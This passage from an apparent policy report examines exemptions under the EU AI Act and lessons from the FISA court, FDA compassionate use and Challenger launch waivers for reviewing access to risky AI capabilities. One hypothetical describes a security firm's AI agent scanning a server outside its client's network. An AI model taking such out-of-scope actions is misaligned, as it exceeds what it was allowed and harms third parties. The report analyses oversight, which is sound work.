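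FRA also questioned about 1,000 people in public places and at events. Of these, 37 per cent feared unauthorised use of the data, and 29 per cent said that knowing about the technology might keep them away from a demonstration. The survey was small, and people's answers about what they might do are weaker evidence than a measured fall in attendance. Still, a judge who considers only the missing child could easily overlook this possible effect on everyone else.

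Police can avoid the ban on real-time biometric identification by recording people first and identifying them later. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) asks whether the ban is "much ado about nothing", partly because the Act classes this retrospective identification as high-risk rather than banning it. Once the high-risk rules apply, police will generally need approval from a court or other public authority, in advance or within 48 hours, to use it in targeted searches for suspects.

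An Irish bill that would let police use "biometric analysis" on recordings shows how a definition can affect even the approval requirement. Biometric Update's *Irish regulators clash over legal terms in bill on police use* reports that Senator Alice-Mary Higgins called the term a way to "sidestep" the approval that EU law requires for biometric identification. The justice minister, Jim O'Callaghan, replied that the Act applies regardless of what the Irish parliament passes. He said that analysis only sorts material, whereas identification compares it with a database. Ireland's opt-out complicates his claim that the Act applies, because the opt-out also covers the approval rule for retrospective searches.

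Other laws can still protect people. epicenter.works' *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition* describes how Austrian police compared a photograph from a protest with more than 600,000 stored faces and investigated an innocent person. The campaign group complained, and the data protection authority ruled that the police had acted unlawfully.

### Using a system before its assessment is complete

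The other two exceptions concern high-risk AI. The Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, exam marking, sorting emergency calls and many police tools. A company that supplies a system for one of these uses must normally complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Companies do this check themselves for most listed uses, but some biometric systems need an outside assessor.

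Article 46 lets a market surveillance authority authorize a particular system for use in its own country before the assessment is finished. The applicant must show exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. For example, an ambulance service overwhelmed by an epidemic could ask to use a system that ranks emergency calls by urgency while the system's supplier completes the assessment.

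The approval waives the assessment, but the system must still meet the requirements. The authority must itself conclude that the system already meets them, even though the assessment is meant to establish this. With a hundred callers waiting, the authority might rely on the supplier's early test results and later find that the system ranks callers with strong accents too low.

The permission lasts for a limited period while the supplier finishes the assessment "without undue delay". The Act sets no maximum length for this period, so a slow supplier could keep the permission for a long time if the authority does not press for the results.

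The authority must tell the Commission and the other member states about each permission, leaving out sensitive police information. If none objects within 15 days, the permission counts as justified. If a member state objects, or the Commission thinks the permission breaks EU law or that the system does not meet the requirements, the Commission consults the member state and the companies involved and then decides. If the Commission finds the permission unjustified, the authority must withdraw it. The Act does not say that use of the system has to stop in the meantime.

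In an emergency, police and civil protection services may start using a system without permission, but they must request permission during or after the use, "without undue delay". There is no 24-hour limit. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system and discard its results. This cannot undo actions already taken, such as the order in which an emergency service responded to calls the system had ranked.

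For products such as medical devices, the derogations in the laws governing those products apply. For the listed uses, there is little to waive under Article 46 until the high-risk requirements apply on 2 December 2027.

### Companies that classify their own systems

Under Article 6(3), a company can avoid the requirements without asking anybody. It may conclude that its system does not pose a significant risk even though its use is on the high-risk list. The system has to meet one of four conditions:

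- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- It improves the result of work a person has already completed, for example by polishing the language of a report.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. A school might use such a tool to see whether a teacher's marks are unusually low.
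- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating an applicant's documents.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets a condition for exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance, health or behaviour. Software that ranks job applicants by their predicted performance would therefore stay high-risk, even if the supplier said the ranking only prepared for a manager's decision. US agencies have no such fixed limit when they reclassify high-impact AI.

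The company has to write down its reasoning before it sells the system or puts it into service, and show that reasoning to regulators on request. It must also register the system in the EU database. If a regulator later disagrees, it can order the company to meet the full requirements, and can fine the company if it chose the wrong classification to avoid them. For most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the Omnibus gives this supervision to the Commission's AI Office.

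The Commission had proposed dropping the registration duty for these systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept it, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but removed the requirements for companies to summarise why they consider the system not high-risk and to list the countries where they offer it.

A public entry will still name the condition the company relies on. A reader might learn that a supplier classes its hiring tool as a "preparatory task", but not why. A Portuguese regulator will not be able to tell from the entry whether anyone uses the tool in Portugal. Regulators can still obtain the full reasoning, but they first have to suspect a problem. For police, migration and border systems, the entry is in the non-public section and omits even the condition.

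FRA warned in December 2025, after interviews with developers, sellers and users, that the Act's broad definitions of AI and high-risk AI could create loopholes. The Commission was due to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. They were still in draft when the Omnibus appeared in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

### A judge, a regulator or the company itself

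| | Live identification by police | Early use of a high-risk system | Company's own classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Court or independent authority | Market surveillance authority | The company |
| Main test | Strictly necessary for a permitted purpose, and proportionate | Exceptional public reasons, and the system meets the requirements | No significant risk, one of four conditions, no profiling |
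| Time limit | Set for each use | "Limited period", no maximum | None |
| In an emergency | Start first, ask within 24 hours | Police and civil protection may start first, then ask without undue delay | No approval needed |
| Who else learns of it | Two national authorities; the Commission yearly | The Commission and all member states | Anyone who reads the database, except for police, migration and border systems |

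A judge gains nothing by approving or refusing a police request to use facial recognition at a station, but normally hears only from the police. The travellers at the station do not know about the request and have no lawyer to represent them. The judge may also know little about how often the system mistakes one child for another.

A regulator should understand the technology better. In a crisis, though, the applicant may be its own government, and an ambulance service is hard to refuse. Regulators in other countries are under less pressure, so their right to object is a useful check, but they have only 15 days to examine a system they have never used.

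Of the three, the company knows its system best, but it is also the only one that saves money by reaching a favourable answer. The case for trusting it is mainly practical. Regulators could not approve every document sorter and translation tool in advance without long delays, and most of those tools probably do little harm. Checking a random sample of registered systems each year would avoid most of those delays and give companies a reason to classify carefully.

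### What the Omnibus delayed and added

The European Parliament and Council postponed the requirements for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. They explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Some systems will be exempt for longer. A supplier that lawfully sells at least one unit before the start date can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the requirements, until it changes the design significantly. For example, a company could sell its applicant-ranking software once in November 2027 and go on selling it for years. It would not need a regulator's permission or have to classify the software itself, but the Act's bans would still apply.

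The Omnibus also added two bans that took effect on 2 December 2026. The first covers AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the second covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. The second ban has an exception where national law gives someone a right to handle such material. This exception can cover police investigations and tests of whether a system's safeguards work. The Act itself does not require anyone to apply for the exception, so testers have to know what national law allows before they start.

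Public authorities and their suppliers have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply; the open-ended exemption for older systems does not cover public authorities. A police force that already identifies people from recordings may therefore not need the approval the Act requires for those searches until that date, unless the system's design changes significantly.

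## What older approval systems show about exceptions

Most AI exemption programmes are new, and the organisations that run them publish few figures, so nobody can yet say whether approvers become more lenient over time. Three older American systems have much longer records: a court that authorises secret surveillance, a scheme that lets patients take unapproved medicines, and NASA's waivers of a launch restriction on the space shuttle. None closely resembles an AI developer vetting its customers, but all three handled requests from people with good reasons for wanting an exception.

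### The surveillance court

Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government generally needs an order from a special court before it can wiretap or search suspected spies and terrorists in the United States. The government must show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. An order against an American lasts up to 90 days, and the government can ask to renew it. The target is not told and has no lawyer in court.

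Critics called the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a rubber stamp because for decades it rejected almost no applications. *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, a table compiled by the privacy group EPIC, lists no rejections among more than 15,000 applications from 1979 to 2002, and 17 among nearly 23,000 from 2003 to 2015.

Reggie Walton, then presiding judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, replied in letters to Congress that the official figures counted only final applications, and he described the earlier steps (Walton, 2013). The government normally sends a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A lawyer on the court's staff questions the Justice Department by telephone and writes an analysis for the judge. If the judge has doubts, the staff pass them on to the government, which can add facts, ask for less, request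 a hearing or drop the application.

The court then began to count these changes. From July to September 2013, 24.4 per cent of matters ended with substantive changes to the government's information or to the powers it received. Walton cautioned that deciding whether a change is substantial, and whether the court alone caused it, can be a judgement call. The older method recorded 34 modifications among 1,588 applications for all of 2013, or about 2 per cent.

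Under a 2015 law, the federal courts publish their own count, which treats a proposal as denied if the government drops it after learning that the judge would not grant it. The table gives the results for wiretaps and physical searches, using figures from EPIC, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts and the Justice Department (2026).

| Year | Applications | Granted unchanged | Modified | Denied in part or in full |
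|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,372 | 948 (69%) | 353 | 71 |
| 2024 | 308, one still pending | 228 (74%) | 64 | 15 |
| 2025 | 257 | 157 (61%) | 82 | 18 |

In 2025 the government filed 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance. The court approved all of them, eight with modifications. The Justice Department could therefore truthfully report a 100 per cent approval rate, even though the court changed or refused 39 per cent of what the government first proposed that year.

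The change in counting method also makes it hard to compare the court's decisions over time. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court denied 26 applications in full and 50 in part in 2017, compared with 21 rejections in its entire earlier history. Some of that increase probably reflects the new method. Even within the new figures, a year with more changes could mean stricter judges or weaker proposals.

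Walton also pointed out that judges approve ordinary criminal wiretaps even more often. From 2008 to 2012 they authorised all but five of 13,593 applications, so a very high approval rate is not unique to a secret court. But a defendant can later challenge a criminal wiretap, whereas targets of foreign intelligence surveillance have rarely had that chance, so mistakes in their cases are more likely to go unnoticed.

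### Checking what the judges were told

A judge cannot easily tell whether a confident statement of fact is true. In 2001, after errors in 75 terrorism surveillance applications, the FBI introduced the Woods Procedures. These require an agent to keep a file of documents supporting every factual statement in an application, and a supervisor to sign a form confirming that the file is complete.

The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, tested these files after finding serious errors in four applications to watch one American. His staff visited eight FBI offices and chose 29 applications from more than 700. The court had approved all 29. Horowitz reported in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2020) that the FBI could not find four of the files and did not know whether three of those had ever existed. The other 25 applications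 all contained statements that their files contradicted or did not clearly support, averaging about 20 problems each.

The Justice Department then searched its other records and told the court about 209 errors in 27 of the applications, four of which it considered material. In one of those four, the application said that the target had expressed support for an organisation but left out evidence that he had said it to provoke the police. The department maintained that none of the errors undermined the court's findings of probable cause. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) found another 209 statements without adequate support in the files, though the FBI later located the evidence elsewhere. Of the files for more than 7,000 applications, at least 183 were missing or incomplete.

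Many of the errors were small, such as wrong dates, and the auditors did not claim that the court would have refused any of the applications. They also picked the sample by judgement instead of at random, so the error rate may not hold for the other applications. But the department that had filed the applications decided which errors mattered. The auditors also did not look for relevant facts that agents had left out, and such omissions can mislead a judge as badly as a false statement.

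Accuracy reviews by the FBI and the Justice Department had already found about 390 problems in 39 of the 42 applications they covered in the same eight offices. But the reviewers told each office in advance which application they would check, so agents had time to gather missing documents. FBI headquarters used its field lawyers' reports only to confirm that the reviews had taken place, not to find out whether the Woods Procedures worked.

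An AI developer that accepts an applicant's statement about background checks or client permission has the same problem as the judge. But the surveillance court deals with one regular applicant, which must return almost every week and would lose credibility if a judge caught it exaggerating. Developers deal with thousands of strangers, and a criminal may need only one approval. Developers therefore have to look for invented applications as well as the careless or one-sided ones that are the court's main worry.

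### Unapproved medicines

Drug companies normally cannot supply a medicine outside clinical trials until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. The FDA's expanded access scheme, also called compassionate use, makes an exception for seriously ill patients who have no comparable treatment and cannot join a trial.

GAO counted nearly 5,800 requests from fiscal year 2012 to 2015, almost 96 per cent of them for a single patient. The FDA allowed 99 per cent to proceed. It usually answered emergency requests for one patient within hours and other requests within 30 days. According to RAPS, a society for specialists in medical regulation, the FDA's drug centre approved 99.4 per cent of 1,554 requests in 2016, and its centre for biological products, such as vaccines, approved 96.6 per cent of 203.

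The reviewers did more than these figures suggest. In a sample of 150 non-emergency requests for individual patients that the FDA allowed in 2014, its reviewers had recommended changes to the dose, safety monitoring or consent form in 11 per cent. The FDA may have safety information about an experimental drug that the patient's doctor hasn't seen. If a dose has harmed people in an unpublished trial, lowering it helps the patient more than refusing the request.

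The FDA also sees only requests for drugs that the manufacturer has agreed to supply. Supporters of "right-to-try" laws, which let terminally ill patients get unapproved drugs without the FDA's involvement, say that manufacturers refuse because they fear that a bad reaction could hurt a drug's chances of approval or lead to lawsuits. More than 30 states had such laws when RAPS reported the 2016 figures. Those figures suggest that the FDA rarely blocked access, so a law that bypasses it prevents few refusals and loses the reviewers' corrections.

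The FDA often approved requests without already knowing that the drugs worked. A study of requests from 2010 to 2014, described by RAPS, identified 408 drugs, of which the FDA had approved only 122 for at least one use by September 2015.

Expanded access rarely had serious consequences for drug development. According to slides from the National Academies, the FDA put two of 1,033 commercial drug programmes on full or partial hold between 2005 and 2014 because of a serious reaction in an expanded access patient. This figure addresses the manufacturers' fear for their drug programmes, but it does not measure how many patients the drugs harmed.

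The scheme is a poor model for dangerous AI capabilities because the patient usually bears most of the risk and has agreed to take it. Few doctors have a reason to submit a false request. Approving 99 per cent of requests can be the right policy when almost every applicant is honest and the alternative may be death. But the people put at risk by exploits or pathogens haven't agreed to that risk, and some applicants have strong reasons to lie.

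### Why an approval rate proves little

Suppose an AI developer receives 10,000 applications, 100 of them from malicious applicants. If its reviewers approve 95 per cent of the honest applicants and 10 per cent of the malicious ones, they approve 9,405 honest applicants and 10 malicious ones, 9,415 in total.

Now suppose the developer dismisses its reviewers and has a computer approve 94.15 per cent of applications at random. It again approves about 9,415.

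| | Careful review | Random approval |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 9,415 | About 9,415 |
| Malicious applicants approved | 10 | About 94 |
| Honest applicants refused | 495 | About 579 |
| Malicious applicants refused | 90 | About 6 |

Both methods approve the same share of applicants, but random approval lets in more than nine times as many malicious ones. Publishing the number of refusals would not reveal this difference either, since both methods refuse about 585 people. Random approval would even pass the first of this report's four tests, which is whether approvers refuse or narrow some requests.

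A change in the approval rate is just as hard to interpret. The rate may rise because the developer has become better at spotting false documents and criminals have stopped applying, or because tired reviewers have stopped reading the files.

The approval rate also depends on which applications the organisation counts. FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data* gives a rate of 97.1 per cent for medical devices in fiscal year 2019, based on 67 approvals among the 69 requests that the agency could evaluate. The rate falls to 88 per cent if all 76 requests received are counted. Leaving out requests that could not be evaluated is reasonable, but a developer that leaves out incomplete applications can make its review look more lenient than it is, and one that counts every abandoned form as a refusal can make it look stricter.

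### The space shuttle's launch constraint

The shuttle's two solid rocket boosters used rubber O-rings to stop hot gas escaping through their joints. After a flight in 1985, engineers found that a secondary O-ring in a nozzle joint had eroded, which meant the primary seal had failed. That July NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone had dealt with the problem.

According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The technical reasons given for the first waiver were a leak check and tests in which O-rings had survived erosion. The paperwork then recorded that the constraint had been lifted for the next five flights. The commission also found a handwritten note on the document that read "constraint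 can be lifted by project manager".

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The senior officials at its flight readiness review did not know about the constraint, the reason for it or the six waivers. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold weather could stiffen the O-rings, but managers rejected a delay. The joint that failed was in the booster's casing, so repairing the nozzle joint alone would not have saved the crew. But if NASA had enforced the constraint, the shuttle might not have been flying that January.

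The Rogers Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol managers first failed to recognise the joint problem, then failed to fix it, and finally "treated it as an acceptable flight risk". The sociologist Diane Vaughan tried to explain how this happened in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which is discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. In her account, engineers at first saw the erosion as a departure from the design, but after studying it they decided that the safety margin was large enough to fly. When they found erosion again, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. They gradually came to treat a known defect as normal, a process she called the normalisation of deviance.

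Vaughan found little evidence that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. Waiving a constraint was itself an established NASA procedure. If Vaughan is right, requiring managers to report waivers to senior officials might have changed little, because managers would have reported the erosion as a risk that experts had studied and accepted. Such a requirement could have solved the problem if the main cause was that senior officials did not know about the waivers.

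Each safe flight also seemed to confirm the last decision, but six safe flights are weak evidence. Even if the risk of disaster had been one in ten each time, the chance of six safe flights in a row would have been about 53 per cent (0.9⁶).

The same thing could happen in an AI access programme. Suppose a security firm's AI agent scans a server outside its client's network. Nothing breaks, the firm apologises, and the developer renews the firm's access. When the agent strays a little further the next year, the reviewer may compare the incident with last year's rather than with the rule.

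NASA's engineers could recover the boosters and inspect the seals after a flight, an advantage that a developer lacks when its customer has zero data retention. But people study Challenger because it ended in disaster, so it shows how repeated waivers can hide a danger but not how often they do. Many other waivers may have been sensible decisions that nobody had a reason to investigate.

### Evidence that would show whether review works

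One kind of evidence an organisation could publish without identifying applicants is how often its reviewers change requests before approving them. The surveillance court's figures are useful because they include proposals that the government dropped after a warning. They also come with a definition of a change, which includes a shorter order, a new duty to report or a different description of the target. A developer could similarly count applicants who asked for exploit development but received only malware analysis, and applicants whom its staff persuaded to withdraw. These counts can mislead because applicants who expect cuts may ask for more than they need. Reviewers can also make trivial changes to look busy, so the developer should report what they changed as well as how often.

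Audits would show whether the written justifications were true. Auditors should choose approved applications at random, without warning, and check the statements against evidence from outside the file. If the applicant is a penetration tester, the auditors could ask the client whether it had agreed to the test. They should also look for important facts the applicant left out. Someone other than the applicant or the original approver should then judge how many of the errors would have changed the decision.

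Refusals at renewal can show whether approvers still make a fresh decision. FBI agents had to recheck every repeated fact before asking the court to extend surveillance. Some told Horowitz that they checked only the new facts, and in one case the errors in the first application reappeared in every renewal. A low refusal rate may just mean that most holders behaved well. To check, the organisation could give a second reviewer a sample of renewal files without telling her that anyone had approved them before. If she refused many that the usual reviewer had renewed, that reviewer had probably grown used to problems that a newcomer would not accept.

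Misuse among approved users is the most direct measure, because the review is meant to prevent it. In the example above, one in a hundred approved users is malicious under random approval, compared with about one in 940 under careful review. Suppose investigators closely examine 300 approved accounts chosen at random and can recognise every malicious one. Their chance of finding none would be about 5 per cent under random approval and about 73 per cent under careful review. Finding none would therefore be fairly good evidence that the review was useful.

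Investigators will miss some misuse, especially when the developer keeps no logs or the harmful part happens in a laboratory. The number of known cases therefore means little unless the developer also publishes how many accounts it examined and what it could see in them.

Planted applications avoid some of this uncertainty because the testers know which applicants should fail. A developer could hire an outside firm to apply with a forged contract, a shell company or a stolen professional identity, without telling the reviewers. Of 50 such applications, the careful reviewers in the example would approve about five and the random method about 47. Reviewers who refused everyone would also catch all the fakes, so the overall approval rate is still useful for checking that reviewers are not refusing everyone.

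The test needs enough fake applications to be informative. If reviewers approved two of 20 fakes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 32 per cent. The test would also cover only the tricks the testers had thought of. They would have to change their methods regularly, or reviewers might learn to recognise the tests while missing real criminals. The developer would also have to ensure that an approved fake never received a working account, since someone else could otherwise use the testers' forged company to gain access.
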